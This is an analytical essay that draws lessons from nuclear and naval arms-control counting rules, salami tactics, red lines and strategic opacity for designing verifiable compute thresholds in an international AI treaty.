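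The SALT II treaty (1979) limited launchers of missiles with multiple warheads to 1,200, of which no more than 820 could be on land. If a party had ever flight-tested a missile type with two or more independently targetable warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them, even if the party had also tested that type with a single warhead. A launcher counted toward the limits if the party had developed and tested its type for such missiles, regardless of what it held at the time.

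Flight tests were a good choice because a state is unlikely to rely on an arrangement of warheads it has never flown, and the other side can watch the flights. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* lists radar tracking of test flights as one of the main ways to check these treaties. Telemetry also helped when the Soviets left it unencrypted.

The treaty also prohibited both sides from putting more warheads on an existing type of land-based missile than they had already tested on it. The maximum was ten for the largest Soviet missile and seven for the American Minuteman III. The United States had never deployed the Minuteman III with more than three warheads, and it promised not to do so.

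A state might try to evade a rule based on tests by rehearsing the release of extra warheads without releasing them. Negotiators therefore agreed that if a missile turned and aimed as though to release a warhead, the manoeuvre would count towards its limit even if it released nothing.

President Carter raised another problem with the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, in September 1977. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Carter said that a state could test a new missile with one warhead and later fit it with multiple warheads already proven on another missile. Gromyko, who had thought American instruments could tell the two kinds of missile apart, asked, "Since when was the U.S. a technically underdeveloped country?" But better instruments would not have solved the problem Carter raised, because the test would have involved only one warhead.

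START I set a minimum warhead count for a new missile based on what it could lift. The minimum was 40% of the missile's throw-weight (roughly, the weight it can deliver) divided by the weight of the lightest warhead tested on it, rounded down. For example, a missile with a throw-weight of 1,100 kilograms and a lightest warhead of 100 kilograms would count as carrying at least four warheads, even if it had only ever flown with one.

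### Derazhnya and Pervomaysk

The SALT II rule caused a dispute over two Soviet missile fields in Ukraine. In autumn 1976 Fred Iklé told Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, in his *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, that the fields had 180 launchers, all of the type the Americans associated with the SS-19, a missile with multiple warheads. Intelligence indicated that some held SS-19s and others the older SS-11, which did not count as a multiple-warhead missile, but there was no hard evidence of how many held each. Soviet negotiators said that more than half the launchers held missiles without multiple warheads and asked for the two fields to be treated as a special case.

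If the Soviets were telling the truth, a strict rule would have wrongly counted at least 91 launchers against them, or 11% of the eventual limit of 820. But if the Americans had granted an exemption, Moscow could later have put SS-19s in those silos. The Soviets had tested the SS-19 with up to six warheads, so 91 of them could have carried 546.

Gromyko told Carter that the whole question was "artificially contrived", because American satellites could see the features that distinguished the two kinds of launcher. But he agreed to count every launcher at both fields. He called the decision painful and linked it to Carter's assurance that there would be no separate limit on multiple warheads for the heaviest missiles. The final treaty names both fields. It also required launchers built or substantially altered in future to have external features showing whether they were for missiles with multiple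 warheads.

The concession did little to constrain Moscow at first, because it declared only 608 land-based launchers of this kind when it signed, well under the limit of 820. A state already at the limit would have found it harder to accept an overcount.

### Visible differences between bombers

Aircraft raised a similar problem because the same airframe can serve as a bomber or a tanker. SALT II counted every aircraft of a heavy bomber type unless it had "functionally related observable differences", meaning features visible to satellites that indicated it could not do a bomber's job. The Soviet Union had 31 tankers of a bomber type and agreed to give them such features within six months of the treaty taking effect.

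The treaty applied a weaker test to existing heavy bombers that did not carry long-range cruise missiles. These only had to look different from the bombers that did, even if the difference had no effect on what they could carry. A visible difference makes the bombers easy to count, but the other side still has to trust that nobody will put cruise missiles on the ones that are not supposed to carry them. It would need less trust if those aircraft physically could not carry the missiles.

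### One force under two rules

The START I treaty directly limited each side to 6,000 warheads, but it counted them by agreed rules rather than by their actual number. It attributed a set number of warheads to each existing type of missile, and neither side could deploy a missile of that type with more. An American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads but could carry up to 20. A Soviet one counted as eight and could carry up to 16. These discounts applied to the first 150 American and 180 Soviet bombers of this kind, and any others counted at their full load. A bomber equipped only for other nuclear weapons counted as one warhead, however many it could carry.

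New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 warheads. It counted the warheads actually on each deployed missile, but counted one for every deployed bomber. Neither country normally keeps nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers, so the figure of one was a convention, just as the earlier figure of ten had been.

A hypothetical American force shows how much the warhead total depends on the counting rule. It has 300 land-based missiles, each attributed three warheads but carrying one, and 200 submarine-launched missiles, each attributed eight but carrying four. It also has 60 bombers equipped for 20 cruise missiles each and 20 bombers that can carry 16 bombs each.

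| | START I count | New START count | Weapons it could deliver as equipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 land-based missiles | 900 | 300 | 300 |
| 200 submarine missiles | 1,600 | 800 | 800 |
| 60 cruise-missile bombers | 600 | 60 | 1,200 |
| 20 other bombers | 20 | 20 | 320 |
| **Total** | **3,120** | **1,180** | **2,620** |

The START I total is only 19% too high because its errors happen to partly cancel. It overstates the missiles by 1,400 warheads and understates the bombers by 900. The New START figure is exact for missiles, but the total is only 45% of what the force could deliver. Under SALT I, the same force would have counted as 500 launchers, with the bombers left out.

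New Paradigms Forum's *The "New START" Agreement* objected that, because of the bomber rule, the treaty might not require any real reduction in deployed warheads. In the invented force, the state could take 400 warheads off its submarines and put 400 cruise missiles on 20 additional bombers. Its count would fall by 380, but its arsenal would stay the same size. Whether this matters depends on what each side fears. Bombers are poor weapons for a surprise attack because they take hours to reach their targets. A rule that encourages a rival to rely on them may therefore be worth some inaccuracy in the count.

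Counting real loads also revealed more information, because the two governments had to declare what their missiles carried and let inspectors check. Outsiders could also work out how many American warheads were on submarines. Every American land-based missile carried one warhead and every bomber counted as one, so anyone could subtract both from the published total (PIR Center, 2021). For example, if a state declared 1,400 warheads, 400 land-based missiles and 50 bombers, its submarines would have 950 warheads.

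### Errors that negotiators can choose

A rule that counts too many weapons protects the other side, because the real number cannot be higher than the counted one if the rule's assumptions hold. But the overcount uses up part of the owner's limit, and it can remove a reason for restraint. Under START I, a submarine missile with eight attributed warheads counted as eight toward the limit even if it carried only four. The treaty therefore let each side lower its attributed numbers by up to 1,250 warheads in total. In many cases the state had to destroy the platform that held the warheads and replace it with a new one, so that it could not quickly put the removed warheads back.

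A rule that counts only the warheads loaded on missiles avoids this waste but ignores unused capacity. The missiles in the hypothetical force could carry another 1,400 warheads, which New START would not have counted.

Any rule also encourages states to build what it leaves out. SALT I counted launchers, which encouraged states to put more warheads on each missile. SALT II also counted launchers, so states could still stockpile spare missiles. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Alarming Soviet Developments* reported a Soviet exercise in reloading as many as 40 silos and complained that counting launchers "almost invites" a sudden breakout. SALT II prohibited rapid reloading systems and the storage of extra missiles at launch sites, but the article criticized the wording as too vague.

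*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* reports that the United States and the Soviet Union are widely thought to have mostly complied with their treaties limiting nuclear arms. This is good evidence that states will comply with numerical limits, but much weaker evidence that the limits restrained the danger, because both countries could add thousands of warheads while complying with SALT I's limits on launchers.

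### What to count in AI

Outsiders cannot see how capable a model is while a state is training it, so an AI agreement would need a proxy for capability. Four proxies have been prominent in proposals and research.

| Proxy | What it stands for | When the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | How much training a state could do | The state rents chips abroad, or newer chips do more work each |
| Cluster size | How quickly one site could finish a large run | Developers divide a run among sites, or the cluster only serves customers |
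| Power | How many chips are working, and how hard | Chips need less energy per operation, or the power goes to permitted work |
| Declared FLOP | How capable the resulting model will be | Methods improve, the count omits part of the work, or the declaration is false |

Counting chips is most like counting launchers. The rule would be simple, but it would overcount heavily if it assumed that every chip was used for training. At full speed, 10,000 H100s perform 10^25 operations in under 12 days, so the rule would count a site that only answered customers' questions as completing about 31 runs of that size a year. The company would have to give notice of runs that never took place under Daley's agreement, or shut the site down under a ban. The Soviet Union could accept an overcount of missiles partly because its silos had no commercial use.

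The bomber rules suggest a way to reduce the overcount for clusters. A company could build its inference clusters with connections between chips too slow for conventional training, and the agreement could then exclude them or count them at a discount. Like a missing bomb bay, slow connections would limit what the clusters could do, but they would be a less secure safeguard. Satellites cannot detect network cables, a company might replace the cables quickly, and slow connections would not prevent reinforcement-learning rollouts or rule out low-communication training.

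A power limit has a simpler weakness, because a site with more efficient chips can do more training within the same limit. Negotiators could adjust the limit for each chip type, but they would then need to know which chips were at the site, and measuring power was partly meant to avoid that.

Declared FLOP is the closest of the four to what most proposals are meant to limit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty around it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt progress towards AI far more capable than humans. Their draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. They deliberately set the limits low because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. The draft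 would have banned the training of DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10^24.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets a higher threshold with milder consequences. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which places extra safety duties on the developer but does not ban the model. The two models above would fall below this threshold. A developer can argue that its model lacks these capabilities despite its size, and the European Commission can designate a smaller model that has them. SALT II gave the Soviet Union no comparable way to show that a particular silo held a single-warhead missile. The European rule works because the Commission has authority over the developers. For a similar rule to work between rivals such as the United States and China, they would have to create a body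 whose rulings both accepted.

Scher and colleagues argue that verification is practical because frontier development takes thousands of specialised chips. This supports their upper threshold better than their lower one, since ten H100s at 40% utilisation could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a month. To monitor every such run, the coalition would have to track very small groups of chips, so the draft also provides for locating existing chips, tracking new ones and checking what they are used for.

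Any FLOP count also needs a definition of training. The definition in the AI Act's preamble includes fine-tuning and synthetic data generation as well as initial training. A similarly broad definition in a treaty would cover much of the computation used for reinforcement learning rollouts, which monitors would have trouble distinguishing from ordinary inference.

The comparison between FLOP thresholds and warhead limits is weakest in how long each stays useful. Missiles improved while New START was in force, but its limit of 1,550 still meaningfully limited warheads throughout. A FLOP threshold loses its force sooner, as training methods become more efficient. MIRI's draft therefore lets the parties change the thresholds. It also restricts research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify, which would help preserve the link between FLOP and capability.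 But research is much harder to monitor than chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* also recommends updating a compute threshold. In a treaty between rivals, lowering the threshold would need the consent of whichever side was gaining most from the old one.

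## Salami tactics and staying just under a limit

A state can weaken a limit without openly defying it. It can build up to the limit, which is legal. It can commit a series of breaches that are each too small to provoke a response, which is the usual meaning of salami tactics. Or it can complete one large breach so quickly that its rival must accept the result or take drastic action to reverse it, which strategists call a fait accompli.

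Under Daley's agreement, a training run at 90% of the threshold would be legal crowding. Several undeclared runs slightly above the threshold would be salami tactics. A secret run far above it, discovered after the state had copied the model, would be a fait accompli. The remedy for crowding is a better limit, because nobody has broken the existing one. Small breaches matter only if somebody adds them up, and a fait accompli succeeds because others discover the run too late.

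*Salami Tactics* (2021) treats each slice as a small fait accompli within a long rivalry. It cites the political scientist Dan Altman's finding that since the First World War states have gained territory about nine times as often by fait accompli as by threat. But since 1918 only a few states, such as the claimants to the Spratly Islands, have repeatedly taken territory from the same rival in peacetime. People who warn of salami tactics are therefore often worried about the next step rather than describing a long series of earlier ones.

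### Why small steps go unanswered

The American economist Thomas Schelling gives the classic account of salami tactics in *The Art of Commitment*. He describes a child who has been told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades a little deeper, and at each stage he can argue that hardly anything has changed.

Salami tactics work when the victim judges each step by itself. Suppose each step does the victim x units of harm and responding would do c units, where x is less than c. The victim never responds, and after n steps it has suffered nx. If c is 10 and x is 3, four steps do 12 units of harm, which is more than a response would have done.

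The victim may still have no reason to respond at the fourth step. If it cannot undo the earlier steps, it would pay 10 to recover 3. A response is worthwhile only if

harm it would undo + future harm it would prevent > c

The formal model in *Salami Tactics* gives essentially the same condition. If the victim knew after the first step that three more would follow, it would act at once, because undoing the first and preventing the rest would save 12. If it thought there was only a 50% chance of the other three, it would expect to save 7.5 and would wait. The violator therefore gains by making each step hard to reverse and by persuading the victim that no more will follow. Schelling notes that the violator can also pretend that a step was accidental or unauthorised, and withdraw if anyone objects.

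The victim could instead commit to responding once the total harm reaches 10. The violator would then stop after three steps, at 9. The commitment caps the damage but gives the violator a new limit to stay just under. It is also hard to believe, because at the fourth step the victim would still give up 10 to recover 3. An inspector who promises regular visits to a complying state has the same difficulty being believed.

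Schelling suggests that a state may deter small steps by sometimes responding when it does not have to. If the violator gains 3 from each unanswered step and loses 12 when the victim responds, a chance of response above 20% is enough to deter it. Under an arms control agreement, however, unpredictable responses would sometimes fall on a state that had made an honest mistake.

A threat also needs a clear trigger. *Credible Commitments*, a lecture on deterrence, describes a hypothetical in which the Soviet Union takes West Berlin in stages. The Soviets send a division to calm a border clash, close the road corridor, and let East Germany offer to supply the city. No single stage is plainly an invasion, so a promise to resist an invasion might never take effect.

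### Red lines in nuclear nonproliferation

A red line is a limit that a state promises to punish others for crossing. States trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have drawn many red lines, and governments seeking the bomb have exploited four kinds of weakness in them.

A line may be arbitrary. One more kilogram of enriched uranium looks much like the last, so punishing a state for it seems out of proportion, whereas a nuclear test is conspicuous. A line may be imprecise, as India showed in 1974 when it called its first test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". It may be incomplete, as when the United States worked in the 1970s to stop sales of plutonium extraction plants while Pakistan also pursued a bomb through uranium enrichment. Or nobody may be able to tell when a state has crossed it. *A Redline for Iran?* (Brewer and Miller, 2021) points out that turning enriched uranium into a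 deliverable weapon is harder to detect than enrichment because inspectors do not track that work.

Iran provides examples of both crowding and slicing. In 2012 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the United Nations that Iran must not accumulate enough medium-enriched uranium for a bomb. Iran kept its stockpile below the amount he had in mind, partly by converting some of the uranium into another chemical form, while it continued to install centrifuges.

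Iran turned to salami tactics later. The 2015 nuclear deal had kept it about a year away from having enough material for a bomb. The United States left the deal in 2018, and in May 2019 Iran announced that it would stop observing some of the limits. *Seeing Red in Trump's Iran Strategy* (Brewer and Nephew, 2019) describes how the Trump administration responded by insisting on the limits of a deal it had itself abandoned. Iran continued step by step, and by the end of 2021 Brewer and Miller estimated that it was probably a month away from having enough material. Salami tactics had worked for years, but they did not stop Israel and the United States from bombing Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

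Lebovic (2016) argues in *Red Lines and Green Lights* that American policy relied too much on tangible indicators and paid too little attention to what Iran wanted. This is a fair criticism of any numerical limit, since the same stockpile is more worrying if the government holding it has decided to build a bomb. But intentions are much harder to verify than stockpiles, and rivals are unlikely to agree on a treaty that depends on judging each other's intentions.

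A compute threshold is precise on paper, but it is arbitrary, only partly verifiable, and incomplete if it leaves out other ways of improving a model. It may still be better than a vaguer line. Under one proposal, the United States and China would deter dangerous AI development by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* argues that the proposal's red lines are unclear and that nobody could monitor them.

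### The 10,000-ton cruiser

The naval treaties between the world wars show how a limit can become a target. For cruisers, the Washington treaty of 1922 set only a maximum size of 10,000 tons and a maximum gun calibre of eight inches. Most cruisers of the time were much smaller than 10,000 tons, but the limit was set there partly because Britain wanted to keep some that were nearly that size. Within a decade all five signatories were building cruisers at or near the maximum, because none wanted its ships to face larger ones.

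The London treaty of 1930 limited the total tonnage of British, American and Japanese cruisers, with separate allowances for heavy cruisers and for light cruisers, whose guns could not exceed 6.1 inches. Japan designed the Mogami class with fifteen guns of almost exactly that calibre, and the United States responded with ships carrying fifteen six-inch guns. After the treaties lapsed, Japan refitted the Mogamis with eight-inch guns. Apart from the ships' weight, all of this stayed within the treaty limits while they were in force.

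Several navies also exceeded the tonnage they declared. Italy's Zara class cruisers weighed roughly 11,500 tons and Japan's Myōkō class about 11,000, though both countries declared 10,000. The Mogamis were well above their declared 8,500. Rivals could not easily check these figures because the treaty counted a ship's weight with its crew, ammunition and stores aboard but without fuel. No warship goes to sea without fuel, so an observer could not work out the treaty weight from how low the ship sat in the water. In 1936 the Italian cruiser Gorizia put into Gibraltar for repairs after an explosion, and the British dockyard found that she was overweight, nearly five years after she entered service. Italy faced no penalty, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936.

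Some excess weight was accidental. Designers had to estimate a ship's weight years before it was finished, and navies added equipment during construction. Estimates could also be too high, and the American cruiser Pensacola came out about 900 tons too light. A treaty needs some tolerance for errors like these, but once everyone knows that a 15% excess will be accepted, the real limit rises from 10,000 tons to 11,500.

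### Further training and divided runs

A developer can train a model to just below a compute threshold and later train the same model further. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines this problem in two laws. The European Union's AI Act counts the "cumulative" computation used for training. A 2023 American executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, left it unclear whether later fine-tuning counted.

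Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, because they find that it produces a measurable improvement, of about 2%, from around that point. The proposal would exempt routine adjustments, but if regulators applied it to each round separately, a developer could avoid it by splitting fine-tuning into smaller rounds. Suppose the compute threshold is 3 × 10^25 FLOP and a developer trains a model with 2.4 × 10^25. Two further rounds of 14% each would bring the total above the threshold, to 3.07 × 10^25, but neither round would count.

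Pistillo and Villalobos also examine ways of getting more from the same training compute. Training a new model with the help of an existing one can cut the compute needed by up to about tenfold, so they suggest that regulators adjust their count for this. A run of 4 × 10^24 FLOP might then count as 4 × 10^25. Enlarging a trained model instead of starting again saves 20–76% of the compute. Letting a model compute 100 to 1,000 times longer on each problem can usually make up for about a hundredfold less training compute, though a company with millions of customers could rarely afford to do that for every answer. They caution that these estimates come from experiments that were not designed to measure savings.

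*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) uses the term "compute structuring" for dividing a training run among cloud providers to stay below a threshold, and leaves open how likely anyone is to try it. In American banking law, structuring means splitting cash transactions to avoid a report, which is an offence even if the money was legally earned. A treaty could copy that rule, but its secretariat could not seize a government's records to prove why it split a run, as a prosecutor can with a bank customer's records.

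### Rising efficiency under a fixed cap

The largest erosion requires no breach and no planning, because training methods keep improving. If efficiency multiplies by g each year, a run at a share s of the cap is equivalent after t years to

s × g^t

times the cap in original terms. With threefold yearly gains, a run at 90% of the cap is equivalent after two years to 0.9 × 3² = 8.1 times the cap.

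Estimates of the yearly gain vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts it at roughly two to six times. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects four estimates that differ by an order of magnitude. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models of equal ability directly and finds a median of about ten times a year, but calls the method quite unreliable because so few cases exist.

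| Estimate | Gain per year | A run at 90% of the cap after two years, in original caps |
|---|---|---|
| Gains that do not depend on the scale of training (Tadepalli) | 1.09 | 1.1 |
| Low end (*International AI Safety Report 2026*) | 2 | 3.6 |
| Language-model pretraining, 2012–2023 (Tadepalli) | 2.7 | 6.5 |
| Inference on science questions (Tadepalli) | 3.2 | 9.3 |
| High end (*International AI Safety Report 2026*) | 6 | 32 |
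| Direct comparison of models (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | 10 | 90 |

The pretraining figure fits a training cap best, since the inference figure measures how efficiently a finished model runs. Threefold is therefore only a reasonable assumption.

The very low figure in the first row reflects a dispute about what earlier estimates measured. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many improvements help large runs far more than small ones. At 10^16 FLOP, ten years of progress may have raised efficiency only about 20-fold, compared with a common estimate of 22,000-fold. A low cap might therefore stay effective longer than a high one. The paper also attributes 72% of the gains, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the adoption of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. If progress comes in jumps like this, a cap could work for several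 years and then quickly become ineffective.

### How developers have behaved near existing thresholds

If thresholds affected developers' choices the way the Washington treaty affected cruiser design, many models should fall just below a threshold. Nobody appears to have published a test of this. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter, whom Pistillo and Villalobos quote, argues that the European threshold gives developers an incentive to stay under it, but this is a prediction rather than an observation.

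The little evidence available shows developers crossing compute thresholds. Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024. No known model had reached the American reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP by then, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the largest training runs have now probably exceeded it. These counts do not rule out smaller developers clustering just under a threshold, and such a cluster would be hard to detect because many companies do not publish their training compute.

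Even good evidence of this kind would be of little use for predicting how developers would respond to a treaty. Crossing the European threshold brings extra safety duties, which a company with a valuable model can afford to meet. A ban would give developers a much stronger reason to stay just under the limit.

### Remedies

The most direct answer to slicing is cumulative accounting, in which a regulator adds up all the training behind a model, including the training of any earlier model it was built from. Scher and Thiergart describe a version for whole data centres, in which the operator keeps a register of what its chips did and shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. A site with 10,000 H100s could reach 3 × 10^25 FLOP in about 87 days, so its operator would have to account for at least 76% of its chip-hours over a year. If ten such sites might be working together,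 the share rises to nearly 98% at each. The register therefore has to be almost complete when a state might divide a run among sites, and that completeness makes it intrusive.

A running total for each model also never falls, so even routine maintenance eventually reaches the cap. Suppose a company has trained a model to 90% of a cap of 3 × 10^25 FLOP and spends 5 × 10^23 FLOP a month keeping it up to date. After six months the company reaches the cap and must stop updating the model or start again. Regulators could exempt maintenance, but they would have to distinguish it from improvement.

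Graduated responses address the other half of Schelling's problem by lowering c. If the mildest response sets the victim back by 2 and each step harms it by 3, the victim has reason to answer every step. But the violator can take smaller steps or decide to accept the penalty. *Salami Tactics* recommends leaving the decision to escalate with the aggressor, so that the defender does not have to choose whether to start a confrontation. An inspection triggered automatically by an anomaly would do this for small breaches, but it would be less effective against a government that expected to finish its run before the inspectors arrived.

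A buffer zone starts scrutiny well below the prohibited level. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would monitor training runs from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, which would keep a developer from gradually crossing the upper threshold unobserved. Matching the compute of one prohibited run would take 100 unmonitored runs just under the lower threshold. But developers would then crowd just under the lower threshold, and efficiency gains would shrink the buffer. If efficiency tripled every year, a run at the lower threshold would, in a little over four years, match what a run at the upper threshold could originally achieve.

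Scheduled revision deals with that erosion by lowering the cap each year. If the cap fell automatically unless both parties voted to hold it, the side that benefited from the old cap could not block a change by refusing to negotiate, but it could still leave. In 1936 Japan walked out of a naval conference two months before Britain, the United States and France agreed to limit new cruisers to 8,000 tons.

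The schedule might also use the wrong rate. If the cap fell threefold a year while efficiency only doubled, after two years developers could train only to 44% of the original level. If efficiency rose sixfold a year, they could train to four times that level. A periodic review of measured progress would be more accurate than a fixed rate, but it would give each side a reason to dispute the measurements or hide its best methods.

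Lowering the cap also makes it harder to monitor. Two threefold cuts would reduce a threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP to about 3.3 × 10^24. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s, too small for satellites to recognise reliably, could then reach the threshold in a little over three months instead of almost two and a half years.

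## Strategic opacity

Strategic opacity is a state's lasting policy of leaving its capabilities uncertain. It exploits a rival's ignorance of what the state already has, whereas salami tactics exploit a limit whose position both sides know. A state can follow this policy without breaking a rule or facing an accusation. For example, a government that never says whether it has trained an unreleased model is being opaque. If a rival accuses it of an undeclared training run and it blames a private firm, it is relying on plausible deniability. If it disguises a cluster's power use, it is jamming a signal.

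Both unarmed and armed states can have reasons for opacity. An unarmed state may hope to deter enemies by leaving them unsure whether it is armed, a strategy some writers call deterrence by doubt. An armed state may want to avoid the sanctions or pre-emptive attack that an open declaration could bring.

### A model of refusing inspection

*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a small power that may try to build advanced weapons and a larger power that may attack it. An earlier model by Joel Sobel took each state's strength as given and found that ambiguity helps weak states and frustrates strong ones. Baliga and Sjöström let the small power choose whether to arm, and find that ambiguity can then help the larger power too.

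In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a small power secretly decides whether to start a weapons programme, which may fail. Once it knows the result, it decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes. A larger power then decides whether to attack. The larger power may be a dove, which would not attack even an unarmed state, a hawk, which would attack even an armed one, or an opportunist, which attacks only if it thinks the state is probably unarmed. The small power does not know which type it faces. The larger power cannot rule out that the small power is what they call "crazy", which could mean, for example, that it might share its weapons with terrorists.

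The following numbers are invented:

- An attack costs the small power 10 if it is unarmed and 2 if it is armed.
- A weapons programme costs 1.8 and succeeds half the time.
- The larger power's gain from attacking an unarmed state is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 10. Attacking an armed one costs it an extra 10.
- Leaving an armed state alone costs the larger power 2 if the state is normal and 12 if it is crazy. There is a 10% chance that it is crazy.

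If inspections always reveal the truth, the larger power attacks an unarmed state whenever its gain is above 0, which is half the time. It loses 3 on average by leaving an armed state alone, so it attacks one only if its gain is above 7, which is 15% of the time. A successful programme therefore cuts the small power's expected loss from 5 to 0.3. Even with a 50% chance of failure, a programme is worth more than 1.8 to the small power, so it always starts one.

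If the small power never admits inspectors, the larger power's decision cannot depend on whether the weapons exist. A programme's only benefit is then to reduce the harm from an attack, by 8 if it succeeds, so it is worth starting only if the chance of attack is above 45%. The larger power would attack about half the time if normal states never armed, which would make arming worthwhile, but only about a third of the time if they always armed, which would not. In equilibrium, a normal state starts a programme 31% of the time, and the larger power attacks if its gain is above 1.

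| | Inspections always reveal the truth | Inspections never happen |
|---|---|---|
| **A normal state starts a programme** | 100% | 31% |
| **The small power ends up armed** | 50% | 19% |
| **An armed state is attacked** | 15% | 45% |
| **An unarmed state is attacked** | 50% | 45% |
| **Overall chance of attack** | 32.5% | 45% |

Ambiguity partly replaces the weapons, because doubt protects an unarmed state that inspections would expose. In this example every type of larger power prefers ambiguity, since each is less likely to face an armed opponent. By giving up inspections, the larger power in effect promises not to attack every unarmed state it could have found. But if its gain is between 1 and 7, it also mistakenly attacks an armed state that it would have left alone had it known about the weapons. These mistakes raise the overall chance of war and leave the small power slightly worse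 off than under full disclosure, with an expected loss of 4.50 instead of 4.45.

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, neither an armed nor an unarmed state wants to admit inspectors. If an unarmed state admits them, its chance of being attacked rises from 45% to 50%. If an armed state does, the larger power concludes that it is crazy and attacks 60% of the time. That conclusion is an assumption about an event that never happens in equilibrium. Baliga and Sjöström defend it by arguing that a crazy state has the most to gain from being left alone with its weapons.

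The larger power's benefit from ambiguity depends on what the programme costs. At a cost above 1.9, a normal state would not arm even if inspectors were sure to expose it, so the larger power gains nothing from ambiguity and the usual case for inspections holds. At a cost of 1.6, more than half of normal states start a programme even without inspections, and some opportunists would prefer to know the truth.

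### A demand for inspections

Baliga and Sjöström also let the larger power send a message before the small power decides whether to arm. The message is cheap talk, so sending it carries no penalty and binds nobody. At a programme cost of 1.6, opportunists with gains between about 0.8 and 2.8 demand inspections, because their decision depends most on what inspectors would find. Every other type of larger power sends a conciliatory message.

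A state that hears a demand for inspections starts a programme and reveals any weapons it obtains, so it ends up armed half the time. A state that hears a conciliatory message refuses inspections and ends up armed 29% of the time. The demand therefore increases the risk of arming, even though the inspectors work perfectly.

Hawks send the conciliatory message too, because they want to attack an unarmed opponent. If there are too many hawks compared with doves, the small power stops believing the message and the arrangement collapses. The arrangement survives as long as hawks make up less than 40% of hawks and doves combined, and here they make up 23%.

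### Israel

Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, although most governments believe it does. It has not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it has no duty to let inspectors find out.

The model explains little of this. In the model, doubt deters because the larger power does not know whether the weapons exist, but Israel's enemies have long assumed that they do. Israel also built the weapons, so ambiguity did not replace them. Israel more likely stays silent because an open declaration could bring sanctions or set off a regional arms race, a reason that Baliga and Sjöström mention but leave out of their mathematics. American officials who hid what they knew about Israel's programme in 1969 had a similar fear. Israel's silence works even if nobody is fooled, because other governments can avoid responding to what Israel has not announced.

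### Iraq from 1991 to 2003

Iraq is a closer match because it kept others in doubt about its weapons after it no longer had them. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the American-led invasion of 2003, concludes in *Regime Strategic Intent* that Iraq had essentially no chemical, biological or nuclear capability left after 1991. Saddam Hussein wanted the United Nations to lift its sanctions and intended to rebuild that capability once it had, mainly because of Iran. He believed that chemical weapons had stopped Iranian offensives in the 1980s, and that fear of such weapons had kept the coalition from pressing on beyond Kuwait in 1991.

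Charles Duelfer, who led the Iraq Survey Group's search for weapons of mass destruction, testified that Saddam's deliberate ambiguity was meant mainly to deter Iran, not to threaten the United States, according to the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL. Until late 2002, many senior Iraqi officers did not know whether Iraq had the weapons. Baliga and Sjöström cite an account in which Saddam told his inner circle that Iraq had none but refused to remove the doubt because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack. Much of the evidence about his motives comes from prisoners who feared prosecution, and the Group warns that some of them shifted blame or withheld what they knew.

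Saddam also needed the inspectors to believe that he had disarmed, or the sanctions would stay. His government tried to do both by cooperating partially. In 1991 it declared some of its missiles and chemical weapons and hid its nuclear and biological programmes. That July, Saddam ordered officials to destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons in secret, and they failed to document the destruction properly. In August 1995 his son-in-law Husayn Kamil, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then admitted it had hidden missiles and parts, but said it had destroyed them by the end of 1991.

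The Group later found no evidence that Iraq had kept any of these missiles. But in 1995 the inspectors could not confirm Iraq's claim, and its admission proved that its earlier declarations had been false. The inspectors became more suspicious and intrusive, although Iraq's account was now closer to the truth.

Obstruction was also weaker evidence of hidden weapons than it looked, because an unarmed Iraq might have obstructed inspectors to worry Iran. If, for example, an armed Iraq would certainly have obstructed them and an unarmed Iraq would have done so 80% of the time, obstruction has a likelihood ratio of 1.25. That raises the probability of hidden weapons from 50% to only about 56%. An observer who overlooked Iraq's wish to worry Iran would have drawn a much stronger conclusion.

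The Security Council disagreed about what to do next. France, Germany and Russia argued in early 2003 that the inspections were working and should continue, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. The United States and Britain gave up seeking a second resolution and invaded Iraq in March.

The invasion does not fit the main version of Baliga and Sjöström's model, in which opportunists attack weak states, because the American government said it was attacking Iraq for having the weapons. Baliga and Sjöström briefly describe this kind of attacker, a "tough dove" that would leave an unarmed state alone but attack one it thought was armed. Iraq's best protection against a tough dove would have been proof that it did not have the weapons.

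A model with two enemies describes Saddam's position better. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* considers a state facing one adversary inclined to attack if it is weak and another inclined to strike first if it is becoming strong. Saddam could not reassure Washington without also revealing to Tehran that he was weak. Ambiguity made some sense given his beliefs that an American invasion was unlikely and that Iran was the lasting danger. Disclosure would have saved him only if the weapons were the Americans' real reason for invading, which is still in dispute.

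### When states reveal what they have

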